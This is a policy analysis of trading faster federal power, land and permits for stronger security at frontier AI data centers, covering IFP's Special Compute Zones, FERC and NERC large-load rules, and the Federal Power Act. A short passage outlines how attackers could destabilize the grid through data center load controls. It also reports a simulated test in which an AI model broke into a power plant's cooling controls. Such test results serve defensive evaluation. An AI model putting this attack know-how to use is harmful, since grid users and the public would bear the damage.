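The study recommends that agencies rank sites by energy cost and grid access before they invite proposals, and that they plan the power supply and the buildings together from the start. It also calls for formal guidelines on how the government and its private partners should divide risks, security responsibilities and eventual cleanup. Those guidelines would be a good place to state who must protect model weights when one company holds the lease, another runs the data center and a third owns the model.

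### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge and the White House accord

Two agreements that might look like conditions for getting a federal site are voluntary. Trump announced the first, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, on 4 March 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI promised to "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their data centers and to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. They also promised to coordinate with grid operators to provide backup generation in emergencies. The pledge protects other customers from higher bills and has no AI safety terms.

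Data Center Frontier presents the pledge and the federal help as a bargain, but the connection seems to be political rather than legal. NNSA called the Savannah River project "consistent with" the pledge, yet neither Amentum nor QTS, which received the first FAST-41 treatment, was among the seven companies that signed it in March. RAND recommends that agencies ask bidders how they would meet the pledge, which suggests that agencies were not yet routinely asking.

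The second agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, deals more directly with AI safety. Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and there is no public evidence that a company must sign it to lease federal land. The Army published its request for the nine bases seven weeks after the signing, and the National Law Review does not list the accord or an outside audit among the terms.

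## What would a trade of faster power for stronger security involve?

No federal site is known to require model-weight protection in return for a lease, but several organisations have proposed such a trade. The most detailed proposal is IFP's plan for Special Compute Zones, which would give developers faster permits and financing in return for stronger security.

### The argument for the trade

The case for the trade rests on four claims: model theft harms the public, competition leads companies to spend too little on preventing it, companies put a high value on early power, and the government can therefore offer faster power in return for stronger security.

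When someone steals a model, the developer loses part of its commercial advantage, but other people bear the risk that the thief will misuse it. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version of the plan by IFP's Tim Fist on rebuilding.tech, lists hacking, mass persuasion and faster weapons design among the possible uses. The harm from a theft depends on what the thief could get otherwise. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in a March letter to the White House that America's lead over China was not wide and was narrowing. If China will soon train an equally good model, a theft saves it months rather than years. That weakens the first claim, although a few months could matter a lot if the model is good at hacking, and some thieves could never train a model themselves.

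The claim is that companies underinvest in security partly because they fear falling behind rivals and partly because they have little reason to pay to prevent harm to others. As evidence, IFP quotes RAND's 2024 conclusion that protection against sophisticated attackers needs investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". That supports the existence of a gap, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from competition. IFP also attributes the gap to a lack of expertise, since private companies generally don't know how to stop the best attackers. If so, compensating companies for security costs won't be enough, and the intelligence agencies will have to help them.

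Early power is valuable because an idle chip wastes far more investment than it saves in electricity. At 2024 prices, IFP put the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 for each Nvidia H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over an assumed four-year life. Electricity for the chip cost about $550 a year. A chip that sits idle for lack of power therefore wastes about $31 of investment a day and saves about $1.50 in electricity. The prices are out of date, but the gap is wide enough that a developer with chips on hand would pay far more than the normal price of power to get it sooner.

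The exchange works only if the government can supply power faster than developers can get it elsewhere, and withholds it from developers who reject the security terms. IFP's plan is mostly about how to supply power faster.

### Special Compute Zones

When IFP wrote its plan in early 2025, its 5-gigawatt minimum was about 50 times the size of the largest AI cluster (a group of linked computers that can train one model). Together the zones might eventually reach tens or hundreds of gigawatts. Training clusters don't have to be near their users, so IFP would put the zones where developers can build power supplies quickly. It suggests federal land, areas with nuclear plants or good geothermal resources, and the sites of coal plants that are about to close. In early 2025, 74 coal plants with a combined capacity of 35 gigawatts were due to retire by the end of 2029.

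An "AI data center czar" would coordinate the agencies, starting with an inventory of federal land and of old energy facilities that could qualify for Energy Department loans.

The loans matter because IFP wants some zones to use new kinds of nuclear and geothermal plants, and investors can't predict what the first ones will cost. A customer's promise to buy the electricity may not be enough to reassure them. NuScale, the first company to get US approval for a small modular reactor design, had an agreement to sell electricity to a group of utilities in Utah. When costs rose, it asked for a price about 50 percent higher and a commitment to buy much more of the output, and the utilities withdrew. IFP wants the government to take on part of this risk by lending early and releasing the money as a project reaches agreed milestones.

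A company planning a small reactor may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design, site studies and licensing before it can draw on a federal loan, because the lender must first complete an environmental review. IFP proposes categorical exclusions from this review for spending that has no significant physical effect, such as design work and buying materials. The Agriculture and Interior departments already have similar exclusions for routine financial transactions. This is one of the plan's more modest ideas and one of the easiest to carry out. The finished plant would still need its nuclear licence and would have to comply with laws such as the Clean Water Act.

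In return, IFP would require "the builders, operators, and users" of the data centers to invest in the security of their supply chains, staff, hardware and networks. Including users would cover AI companies that only rent computers, which Biden's order might have missed. The standards on IFP's list include:

- the top level of the Defense Department's certification for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information
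- the most advanced level of the "zero trust" model from CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, which limits each user to the data and systems needed for a task
- FedRAMP's high-impact standards
- NIST standards for secure software, including an AI supplement, and for hardware that protects sensitive data

Most of these standards were not designed for frontier AI and would not be enough against the best attackers, so IFP also wants the government to do much of the security work. Intelligence agencies would advise operators, screen staff, track chip shipments and help design secure buildings. A "red team" of government hackers would test the defenses. IFP does not set a measurable target such as SL5, which developers might not be able to reach, so officials would have to decide when a campus was secure enough. The commitments cover theft and sabotage but do not cover testing models for dangerous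 abilities.

The size of the zones would limit who could take part. In an October letter, Lehane (2025) described OpenAI's Stargate program as a $500 billion commitment for 10 gigawatts. At that rate, a 5-gigawatt cluster would cost about $250 billion, which very few companies could raise. Critics could fairly object that the public would be helping some of the world's richest firms. The AI Now Institute's *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land* argues that there is little justification for turning over public land to private technology companies at all.

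IFP's defenders could argue that the program would fail without the largest developers, because they own the models most worth protecting. That would justify including these companies, but not subsidising them. The government could reduce the subsidy by charging market rent and making tenants pay for all grid work, as Biden's order did, but it would then have less to offer in exchange for security.

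### What the Defense Production Act could do

IFP proposes using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to get equipment, finance power plants and speed up environmental reviews. The legal basis is firmer for getting equipment and financing plants than for speeding up reviews.

Title I of the act lets the president put defense-related orders first. IFP would use this authority for gas turbines, transformers, switchgear and the materials that go into them. This could move an AI campus up a manufacturer's waiting list. But it would not immediately increase the factory's turbine output, so another customer, perhaps a utility that needs new plants to prevent blackouts, would wait longer. The president would also have to explain why a mostly commercial campus is a defense need. IFP points out that the military already uses commercial AI, for example through OpenAI's partnership with the weapons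 company Anduril. That is a good argument for prioritizing some computing capacity, but a weaker one for prioritizing 5 gigawatts of it.

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a set of policy options from the developer of the Claude models, suggests extending Title I to grid connections. The president could then order a utility to connect a campus on time, but only as a last resort. The paper also suggests using section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary order temporary connections in an emergency. The secretary would have to renew such an order every 90 days, which makes it a poor basis for a campus that will operate for many years. Neither kind of order would add capacity to a power line that is already full.

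Title III, which covers loans, purchases and other financial support, is the best place for security conditions. According to IFP, the act's definition of national defense includes energy production, so a loan for a power plant fits the law well. The government's template for one type of Title III agreement already contains a section of requirements for recipients. IFP also cites programs under other laws. In 2009, companies that received federal smart-grid grants had to adopt cybersecurity plans. The CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, required recipients to show how they would protect manufacturing secrets, and lets the Commerce Department take money back from those that break the rules.

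These examples make a loan with security terms look realistic, but writing a cybersecurity plan is much easier than keeping out a foreign intelligence service. Congress would also have to fund the loans, and a company that can borrow privately on good terms could turn down a federal loan and its conditions.

IFP's boldest claim is that Title III lending might let agencies waive environmental reviews or even override state and local zoning, because it can proceed "without regard to the limitations of existing law". But IFP acknowledges that projects under the act have had to undergo environmental reviews so far, and that federal regulations require them. A developer would take a large risk by relying on the new reading before a court accepts it.

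To support its view that judges would defer to the government, IFP cites *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, a Supreme Court case from 1981. That case was about a Navy facility that could store nuclear weapons, and whether it actually held any was secret. A commercial data center is not much like it. Anthropic's account also makes two of IFP's other shortcuts look less useful:

- IFP would use the existing emergency exception to environmental review. Anthropic asked agencies to write a broader exemption for national security, which suggests that it considered the existing one too narrow.
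- IFP says the defense secretary can exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act without a discretionary review. Anthropic says the exemption becomes available only after the consultations that the law requires.

Anthropic would rely more on ordinary procedure. Agencies could study the general effects of AI data centers before they choose any sites, then use that work in each site's review. They could also reuse existing studies, such as one from 2024 on solar projects that covers more than 30 million acres of federal land in the West. This would save less time than a waiver, but a court would be less likely to block it.

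### When would a developer accept?

The participation condition compares the deal with the developer's best alternative. For a trade of power for security, it can be written as:

**b × (p × m − d) + F > C**

- **b** is the value of running the campus one month sooner.
- **m** is the number of months the government promises to save, compared with the best alternative.
- **p** is the share of that saving the developer expects to get, from 0 to 1.
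- **d** is the number of months that the security work adds.
- **F** is the value of other help, such as a cheaper loan.
- **C** is the cost of security beyond what the developer would have paid for anyway.

A 1-gigawatt campus with an assumed capital cost of $50 billion illustrates the trade. Two figures for Stargate in Lehane's October letter imply a capital cost of $50 billion to $57 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's estimate for the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site is much lower, at $32 billion.

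Developers rarely publish what a month of delay costs them or what they would spend to keep out state hackers, so the other numbers are assumptions. If the campus has to earn back $50 billion over the four-year chip life that IFP uses, it needs about $1 billion a month, which serves as a rough estimate of the revenue lost when chips have arrived but have no power. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because the buildings last longer than four years. A developer that can postpone buying the chips loses much less. If it has spent $15 billion on land, buildings and power equipment, at a 10 percent annual cost of capital, a month of delay costs about $125 million.

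The example also assumes that the extra security costs $2.5 billion, or 5 percent of the capital cost, and adds three months. It assumes no other help, so F is zero.

| Situation | Value of one month | Expected months saved (p × m) | Gain or loss from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips waiting; developer fully trusts a promise to save 12 months | $1 billion | 12 | +$6.5 billion |
| Chips waiting; developer expects half of the promised saving | $1 billion | 6 | +$0.5 billion |
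| Chips waiting; developer expects a quarter of it | $1 billion | 3 | −$2.5 billion |
| Chips waiting; another site is almost as fast | $1 billion | 2 | −$3.5 billion |
| Chips not yet bought; developer fully trusts the promise | $125 million | 12 | −$1.4 billion |

The developer accepts the trade if it already has the chips and expects to save more than five and a half months. If it can postpone buying them, it needs to save 23 months. These figures leave out the advantage of releasing a better model before a competitor does, which could be worth more than everything else in the example.

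The developer's trust in the timetable matters more here than the cost of security. If the developer expects half of the promised saving, eliminating the cost of security would improve the deal by $2.5 billion, while complete trust in the promise would improve it by $6 billion. A government that wants strict security should therefore work first on making its promises reliable.

The three-month security delay is also uncertain and could be longer, because staff screening can take time and special hardware may arrive late. But if a company is waiting for power, it can do much of this work in the meantime. Suppose a building takes two years and its grid connection takes three. The company then has a year to finish the security work without delaying the opening. If the government cuts the wait for power to two years, that spare year disappears. Faster power therefore makes security work more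 likely to delay the opening. Companies can avoid some of this delay by including security in the original design.

Developers have reason to doubt the promised speed. The Energy Department's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* aimed for construction to begin by the end of 2025. By July 2026, Savannah River was the only one of the department's four chosen sites known to have reached lease negotiations. The law firm Perkins Coie describes the leases as "as is, where is", so a tenant's timetable still depends on its electric utility.

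Anthropic wanted utilities to connect new power plants in two or three years instead of four to six, but most of that work is outside the federal government's control. In *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*, Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues (2025) identify permits, regulation and supply chains as the main limits on new grid infrastructure before 2030 and recommend using existing assets more in the near term.

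The government could make its promises more believable by choosing sites that already have a good power supply. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compares 17 Energy Department sites, two private data centers and three retired power plants. Most had moderate potential. The highest-ranked were OpenAI's Stargate site and two Energy Department sites, Pantex in Texas and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri. Neither federal site is among the four the department chose in 2025.

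### Which proposals ask for binding security terms?

IFP is unusual in making government help conditional on security. (Federal regulators would have to carry out its separate proposal on grid connections.) The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, comes closest to IFP's approach. Its *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) urges the Energy Department to consider security when it chooses sites and to develop controls that go beyond commercial standards. It also calls for faster, more predictable environmental reviews. But it recommends that the department ask for ideas on what the controls should be, which leaves their content and enforcement open.

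RAND's *Locating AI Data Centers on DOE Land* (2025), which responds to the same request from the department, covers interest in a solicitation, on-site and off-site energy, and other challenges. RAND's later work on federal sites also concentrates on power, but it does call for guidelines on security responsibilities.

Anthropic mainly asked for speed. It expected a single frontier training run to need a 5-gigawatt data center by 2028, and it wanted the government to lease federal land, speed up reviews and help build transmission lines. It proposed cybersecurity requirements for imported energy equipment such as substations, which could contain hidden access points, but it did not make the help for developers depend on how well they protect their models.

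OpenAI has offered to share computing capacity in return for faster permits, but has not offered stronger security. According to Data Center Dynamics, its 2024 plan for "AI Economic Zones" would have states speed up approvals for data centers and power plants. Local businesses would get a share of the computing capacity in exchange, and public universities might benefit too. In a letter to the Energy Department, OpenAI's Park (2025) asked for faster permits, cheap loans, tax breaks and special electricity rates, particularly for "newer entrants". He made no security commitments and was not sure that building on federal land would save OpenAI time.

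| Proposal | Main help for developers | What developers would give | Binding security terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | Permits, equipment and loans | Protection against state-backed attackers | Yes, as a condition of help |
| CNAS | Federal land and predictable reviews | Security beyond commercial standards | Favors stronger controls but leaves the terms open |
| RAND | Advice on sites and energy | Not a listed topic | Not a listed topic |
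| Anthropic | Land, permits, transmission and grid connections | No model-security commitment | Only for imported energy equipment |
| OpenAI | Permits, loans and tax breaks | Computing capacity for local users | No |

OpenAI is open to some security requirements. In his March letter, Lehane suggested that US export policy could require model-weight security and staff controls at data centers in trusted foreign countries, though he proposed that federal testing of models at home be "purely voluntary". *Star-Spangled AI*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the proposals in OpenAI's wider economic plan hardly call for any safety or security requirements, while asking for protection from state safety laws.

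Leading developers are asking only for speed, so the government may provide it without getting stronger security in return. Trump's July 2025 order largely did this by offering faster permits on private land with no AI obligations. Each benefit that every developer can get without obligations gives them less reason to accept a conditional deal, which reduces m.

To keep its leverage, the government would have to reserve some valuable help for developers that accept the terms, and hand it out in stages. IFP's staged loans could work this way if passing a security inspection were one of the milestones. Permits and grid connections are harder to divide, since a developer needs its permits before it can build and may need the full connection before it can run the whole campus.

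## Can federal regulators make a grid connection depend on security?

In October 2025 the Trump administration asked FERC to speed up grid connections for some large customers, and FERC could have reserved the faster process for data centers that meet security requirements. In June 2026 FERC told the grid operators to propose their own reforms and announced no security condition. The Federal Power Act would probably let FERC require protection for the systems through which a data center could disturb the grid. FERC would find it much harder to use that law to justify requiring data centers to protect model weights or test models.

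### The Energy Secretary's proposal

Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC his proposal on 23 October 2025. His letter, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025), and FERC's page for the case both give this date. A later paper by the Institute for Progress (2026) mistakenly dates the request to August 2025.

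Wright used a law that lets the energy secretary propose rules to FERC. FERC must act on such a proposal but can reject it, as it did in 2018 with an Energy Department plan on power plant pricing. Wright asked for final action by 30 April 2026.

FERC has had standard procedures for connecting large power plants since 2003, but it has not historically regulated how customers connect. Wright wanted similar procedures for customers above 20 megawatts and set out 14 principles for writing them.

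| Principles | What they would do |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Cover only new loads above 20 megawatts that connect directly to the transmission system |
| 3, 5 and 6 | Study large customers together with power plants; where the two share a connection, study the power they would exchange with the grid and install equipment that enforces the limit |
| 4 | Set standard deposits, readiness requirements and withdrawal penalties to deter speculative projects |
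| 7 | Speed up studies for customers that agree to be curtailable |
| 8 and 9 | Make customers pay for all the grid upgrades their project needs, and let them build some of the equipment themselves |
| 10 | Require a reliability study before an existing power plant diverts output to a new customer beside it |
| 11 and 12 | Charge utilities for transmission according to the power a customer may draw, and for grid-balancing services according to its peak demand |
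| 13 | Plan the transition for projects already under study |
| 14 | Require utilities that serve large loads to meet NERC's reliability standards, and have NERC review whether it needs new ones |

A security condition could attach to the benefit that Principle 7 offers curtailable customers. These customers agree to cut their use of grid power when the operator tells them to. Utilities build the grid for the hours of highest demand, so a customer that can stay off it in those hours may not have to wait for new lines or power plants. In comments to FERC, the Institute for Progress (2025) cited a Duke University estimate that the grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new load with little expansion if curtailment averaged 0.25 percent over a year. For a data center, that means giving up the equivalent of about 22 hours of full-power use. Wright asked whether operators could finish the studies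 for curtailable customers within 60 days.

Principle 14 is much weaker. It places duties on utilities and calls for a NERC review, but it does not directly require anything of data centers and does not mention cybersecurity.

### How a compromised data center could disturb the grid

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment. If a large amount of demand suddenly disappears, the frequency of the current rises above 60 cycles a second. If the frequency or voltage moves too far from normal, power plants and other equipment disconnect to prevent damage, which can make the imbalance worse.

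Most large industrial customers change their demand slowly enough for grid operators to adjust. An aluminium smelter, for example, controls its power partly with mechanical switches that take seconds or minutes to move. An AI data center runs tens of thousands of chips under software control, and during training they often work in step. When they all pause to save their progress, demand can drop in a fraction of a second.

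IFP cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that found power demand swung by tens of megawatts even in an early, fairly small cluster. Engineers responded by giving idle chips dummy calculations to keep demand steady. At gigawatt scale, this would waste energy worth tens of millions of dollars a year.

Data centers can also drop off the grid because of their own safety equipment. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a transmission line briefly disturbed the voltage in the eastern United States. Protection systems switched many data centers to backup power, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand at once. IFP, which takes the case from a NERC white paper, calls the resulting jump in frequency dangerous, although no blackout followed. PJM had another incident on 22 July 2026 and has since proposed "ride-through" rules, which would require large computing customers to stay connected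 through brief disturbances, according to The Vanguard USA.

An attacker could try to cause the same effects on purpose. They could take over the software that manages a data center's load and repeatedly start and stop a gigawatt-scale job, or trick the protection systems into switching to backup power. NERC's white paper warned that a hostile actor controlling a single site above 1 gigawatt could affect grid reliability.

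AI may also make such attacks easier. In a test called Cooling Tower, a model has to break into the controls of a simulated power plant and disrupt its cooling. In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the best model completed an average of 1.4 of the seven steps. By May, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. IFP acknowledges that the result does not prove the model could break into a secure power plant or data center.

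The physical part of this argument is strong, because data centers have already dropped large amounts of demand at once in accidents. The deliberate attack is still a projection, and IFP gives no example of one. Under this argument, the systems that need protection are load-management software, cooling controls, backup power and the remote connections that suppliers use to maintain them. Stealing model weights would not require access to any of these systems or change how much power the site draws.

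### IFP's speed-for-security plan

IFP's 2025 comments proposed that a data center should get the fast connection in principle 7 only if it met new NERC security standards. Those standards did not yet exist, and by 2026 IFP expected them to take until at least 2028. It therefore proposed that FERC first put interim controls into the connection agreements of fast-track customers while NERC wrote permanent standards.

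According to IFP's 2026 paper, the interim controls would include:

- an inventory of the equipment and communication links that affect the grid
- separate networks for office computers, AI computing and control systems
- encrypted communications where feasible, multi-factor logins and strict limits on suppliers' remote access
- software patches, and checks on any change to load-management or backup-power settings
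- physical protection for substations, relay panels and backup-power controls
- prompt notice to the transmission operator when a cyber incident could affect demand
- confirmation by an outside assessor before the site takes power and periodically afterwards

Most developers would probably accept these terms if the fast track saved time. IFP's list covers far fewer systems than the protection against state hackers in the earlier 1-gigawatt example, so it should cost less, and developers would need to save less time to make it worthwhile. IFP cites a warning from Dominion Energy that new connections in Northern Virginia could take up to seven years, so there may be plenty of time to save.

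The controls would also help a data center keep the promise that gets it a faster connection, which is to cut demand when the grid operator tells it to. The operator can plan around the data center only if it can rely on those cuts. If an attacker can block the instruction or send a false one, the operator has connected a large customer whose demand it can't reliably reduce.

The plan's main weakness is that data centers outside the fast track would have no new security duties until NERC's standards took effect. A gigawatt site connected through the regular process could cause the same grid disturbance as a fast-tracked one. The outside assessments could also become a formality, since IFP does not specify who would qualify as an assessor or what would happen to a site that failed an assessment after it began operating.

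### NERC's work on computational load

NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024. In March 2026 the task force concluded that the organisations NERC already regulates, such as utilities and grid operators, could not adequately address several serious risks from these loads. NERC then proposed to register some data centers directly, as "computational load entities". According to IFP, the category would cover an entity with at least 20 megawatts of connected load, including at least 1 megawatt of computing, at a single connection of 60 kilovolts or more. A frontier AI data center with a grid connection would easily exceed these thresholds.

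| NERC measure | Date | Who has duties | Does it cover security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 alert, NERC's most serious kind | 4 May 2026 | Organisations already registered with NERC, which must report on their response | It concentrates on modeling, monitoring, operation and control of computational load |
| Reliability guideline | 4 May 2026 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Yes, both physical and cyber security |
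| Registration criteria and first reliability standard | NERC's filing due by 31 December 2026 | Computational load entities, after FERC approval and a transition period | Not among the drafting team's first priorities |

The voluntary guideline contains most of the security advice. It recommends separate networks, encrypted communications, penetration testing and joint plans for responding to incidents, much like IFP's interim controls. The first binding standard will focus on data sharing, connection studies, electrical protection and communication with operators. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was the only commenter to directly raise critical infrastructure protection, and it recommended leaving it to a second phase. The drafters set no date for that phase. They also postponed voltage ride-through, even though the 2024 incident showed why it matters.

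IFP wanted FERC to order NERC to include security in the December filing. NERC would still decide the technical details, which makes sense because an industry ballot and technical review can catch requirements that would interfere with a data center's operation or do little for the grid. But the process is slow, and IFP estimates that the new duties are unlikely to bind data centers before 2028. A developer that connects a campus in 2027 could therefore design and build it without meeting any of them.

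### The June orders and the November filings

FERC did not meet Wright's deadline. On 16 April 2026 it promised to act by the end of June in a "quick, efficient, and legally durable" way (POWER, 2026). On 18 June it issued "show cause" orders giving the six regional grid operators it regulates 60 days to defend their tariffs or propose changes. The operators also had 30 days to explain how they would secure enough generation for existing and new large loads.

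The law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) explains that the orders did not change any tariff or prescribe rules for the operators to adopt. The orders covered five subjects, and security was not one of them. In its announcement, FERC mentioned national security only as a reason to provide power faster. The announcement does not include IFP's interim controls or an order for NERC to write security standards.

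FERC's choice looks cautious. Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) cites energy analysts who said the orders shielded the commission, for now, from lawsuits over the reach of its authority. A national rule on customer connections would have invited such suits immediately. FERC could still go further. Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026) quotes Commissioner David LaCerte as saying that FERC will dictate solutions if the grid operators fail to produce them.

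For anyone who wants a security condition, the difficulty is that FERC did not create a single federal fast track to attach it to. The grid operators have instead designed their own flexible services, and most filed their proposals in mid-November. Holland & Knight describes several ways in which a customer could connect sooner or avoid upgrades by accepting interruptions:

- PJM would offer three new services for customers that can cut their demand within five minutes.
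- The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States, has an interim service that can last up to seven years. It would add another in which customers stop drawing power when the local price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour.
- New York's operator would offer firm service, interruptible service and a connection with no right to draw power.
- California's operator would add an interim flexible connection and leave local utilities in charge of the process.

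None of the terms that Holland & Knight describes deals with cybersecurity or AI models, but PJM's terms show how a grid operator could enforce a security condition without permanently closing a data center. Under PJM's proposal, a customer that fails to cut demand when told to would lose the new service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it. PJM could apply a similar penalty to a customer that failed a security assessment, but the proposal does not include one, and FERC has not yet ruled on the filing. PJM wants several of the changes to take effect on 16 March 2027 and expects the first applications for its faster study process in late November 2027.

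### Three powers in the Federal Power Act

A security condition would have to rest on one of three sections of the act.

**Section 205** requires utilities and grid operators to file their rates and terms with FERC. The terms must be just and reasonable and must not give any customer an undue advantage. FERC mainly judges what the utility proposes, so it cannot use this section to impose a security program of its own. But PJM or another grid operator could propose one, and FERC could approve it.

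**Section 206** lets FERC act on a complaint or on its own initiative. FERC must show that an existing rate or practice is unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory before it can set a replacement. It issued the June orders under this section. To add IFP's controls under Section 206, FERC would need evidence that a fast track without them is unreasonable.

Section 206 also has limits. In 2004, a federal appeals court ruled in *California Independent System Operator v. FERC* that FERC could not use it to replace the operator's governing board. The court held that the section covers only practices that directly affect rates or are closely related to them, and that the choice of a board was too remote.

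**Section 215**, which Congress added in 2005, covers reliability. NERC writes standards, and FERC approves them or sends them back. FERC can order NERC to address a subject but cannot write the standard. The standards bind all "users, owners and operators" of the bulk power system, the network of major power plants and transmission lines, and violators face fines. NERC has traditionally applied them to companies that own or operate those plants and lines. NERC's plan to register data centers relies on the word "users".

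Section 215 is the best basis for cybersecurity rules because its definition of a reliability standard expressly includes cybersecurity protection. Critics of IFP's interim controls could therefore argue that Congress created a special process for grid cybersecurity in section 215, and that FERC should not avoid it by putting similar requirements into connection agreements under section 206.

FERC already uses such agreements to protect the grid, which gives IFP's side a good answer. In 2018 it required new power plants to install equipment that helps stabilize frequency. Its standard agreement for large plants also has a security appendix covering physical, operational and cyber practices. Wright's proposal for connecting large customers is modeled on the same procedures, so a comparable appendix for data centers would be a modest step.

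### *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission*

The Supreme Court considered how far the act's purposes extend in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976). The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups had asked FERC's predecessor to forbid employment discrimination by the companies it regulated. They argued that the commission's duty to serve the "public interest" gave it this power. The commission said it had no such authority.

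The Court agreed that the commission could not issue a general rule against employment discrimination. It accepted that ending discrimination was an important national goal, but held that "public interest" takes its meaning from the purposes of the law in which it appears. The main purpose of the Federal Power Act and the related Natural Gas Act was to encourage "plentiful supplies of electric energy and natural gas at just and reasonable rates".

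The decision left some room for indirect regulation. The commission could stop a company from passing the costs of discrimination, such as compensation or legal fees, on to its customers. The Court also acknowledged that the acts had secondary purposes and that the commission could consider conservation, environmental and antitrust questions. An AI safety obligation could therefore be lawful if it had a clear connection to electricity, but the general importance of AI safety would not be enough.

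A developer's consent would not remove this limit, because a requirement to accept model testing in return for faster power would still be part of a tariff that has to satisfy the act. Courts have also had less reason to accept a broad reading of the act from FERC since 2024, when the Supreme Court told them to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

### Which obligations would pass?

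FERC could probably make a grid connection depend on protecting grid-facing controls. A compromised load-management system can change demand suddenly, so the requirement directly serves reliability. Applying it to large computing sites and not to smelters would also be fair, because computing sites can change their demand much faster. FERC would still have to keep the requirements proportionate, and its legal position would be stronger if it acted through NERC. FERC should also be able to require sites to tell the transmission operator about cyber incidents that could affect demand, because that also directly serves reliability.

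FERC's authority to make a grid connection depend on protecting model weights is doubtful. The best argument for it is that a stolen model with strong hacking abilities could help someone attack the grid. But that link is indirect, because a thief would have to steal the model, use it against a utility or power plant, and succeed where other available models would have failed. If that were enough, FERC could claim authority over almost any dangerous software in the country. The ban on undue discrimination creates another problem. Two 500-megawatt data centers may place the same burden on the grid even if only one trains a frontier model, and FERC would struggle to explain why that one should meet stricter terms for the same service.

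Weights might still get some protection as a side effect. Separate networks, restricted remote access and better physical security make a building harder to break into, but they would not stop a dishonest employee with legitimate access to the weights, or a hacker who attacked the AI company's computing network directly. In its 2025 comments, IFP urged FERC to secure "strategically critical AI technology from our adversaries". The interim controls in its 2026 plan cover only grid-facing systems, which is closer to what the law allows.

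Model testing would be the hardest obligation to defend. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon has no effect on the price or reliability of electricity. A test of its ability to attack power plants is more relevant, but that risk comes from the model's users, who could be anywhere, and not from the data center's grid connection. FERC and NERC also have no evident expertise in judging frontier models. Before connecting a data center, however, a grid operator could reasonably ask for a test of any AI software that controls the site's demand, backup generators or batteries. The test would examine how the software responds to a voltage drop or an order to cut demand, and would not need to include the developer's frontier models.

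## Where does federal authority over electricity stop?

A security condition on grid power must both serve the purposes of the Federal Power Act and concern something that FERC regulates. The act leaves most dealings between a data center and its electricity supplier to the states. FERC relied on this limit in October 2026, when it turned down most of PJM's plan for large customers.

### The line in section 201

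In 1927, the Supreme Court ruled that Rhode Island could not set the price of power that a local company sold to a utility in Massachusetts. No federal agency could set it either, so in 1935 Congress passed the Federal Power Act, which divided authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. Section 201 gives the federal government authority over the transmission of electricity in interstate commerce and over interstate wholesale sales, meaning sales to a buyer that will resell the power. The states keep authority over retail sales to final users, local distribution lines and, with some exceptions, power plants.

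Even a high-voltage line that lies entirely within one state, such as Ohio, normally counts as interstate transmission, because electricity from many plants mixes on a connected grid. States regulate retail sales, even when the power comes from far away.

A data center is usually a retail customer. In its June order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC acknowledged that states regulate the terms of retail sales to large customers, decide which companies may sell to them and control siting. But it claimed exclusive authority over the rates and terms of the interstate transmission service that brings the power to the area.

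### Where a data center's request falls

Usually, the data center asks its local utility for power, and the utility arranges transmission for it. FERC's rules call the party that takes transmission service the "eligible customer". According to Mondaq, this can be a utility, a power marketer or, depending on state law, the data center itself.

One request for power therefore falls under both state and federal rules. The state regulates the retail contract, while the grid operator studies the transmission system under a tariff that FERC approves. If the campus shares a connection with a power plant, FERC's rules also cover the plant's side of the connection.

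The dispute is about the physical connection between a retail customer and a high-voltage line. The Energy Department takes the broadest view of federal power. In an October 2025 proposal, it claimed that connecting large loads to the transmission system "falls squarely within" FERC's jurisdiction, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location*. FERC already regulates how power plants connect, and has regulated how some wholesale customers do, because it treats these connections as part of transmission service. The department reasons that the same should apply to a data center that connects to the same lines.

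State regulators disagree. Their national association, NARUC, has argued that connecting a retail customer is part of retail service, whatever the voltage of the line. Utilities with exclusive service territories have generally sided with the states. They also have a commercial reason to, since a federal process would weaken their control over who connects and on what terms.

FERC has avoided a direct answer. In December 2025 it found that it could decide a case about PJM without settling the question. In June 2026 it claimed jurisdiction over the process for studying transmission requests, because the studies determine which upgrades the grid needs and so affect transmission rates. But it declined to "comprehensively address" its jurisdiction over other aspects of adding large loads, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development*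 (2026). A security condition attached to a faster transmission study would therefore rest on jurisdiction FERC has already claimed. To attach the same condition to the retail connection, FERC would have to establish that its jurisdiction extends that far.

### *FERC v. EPSA*

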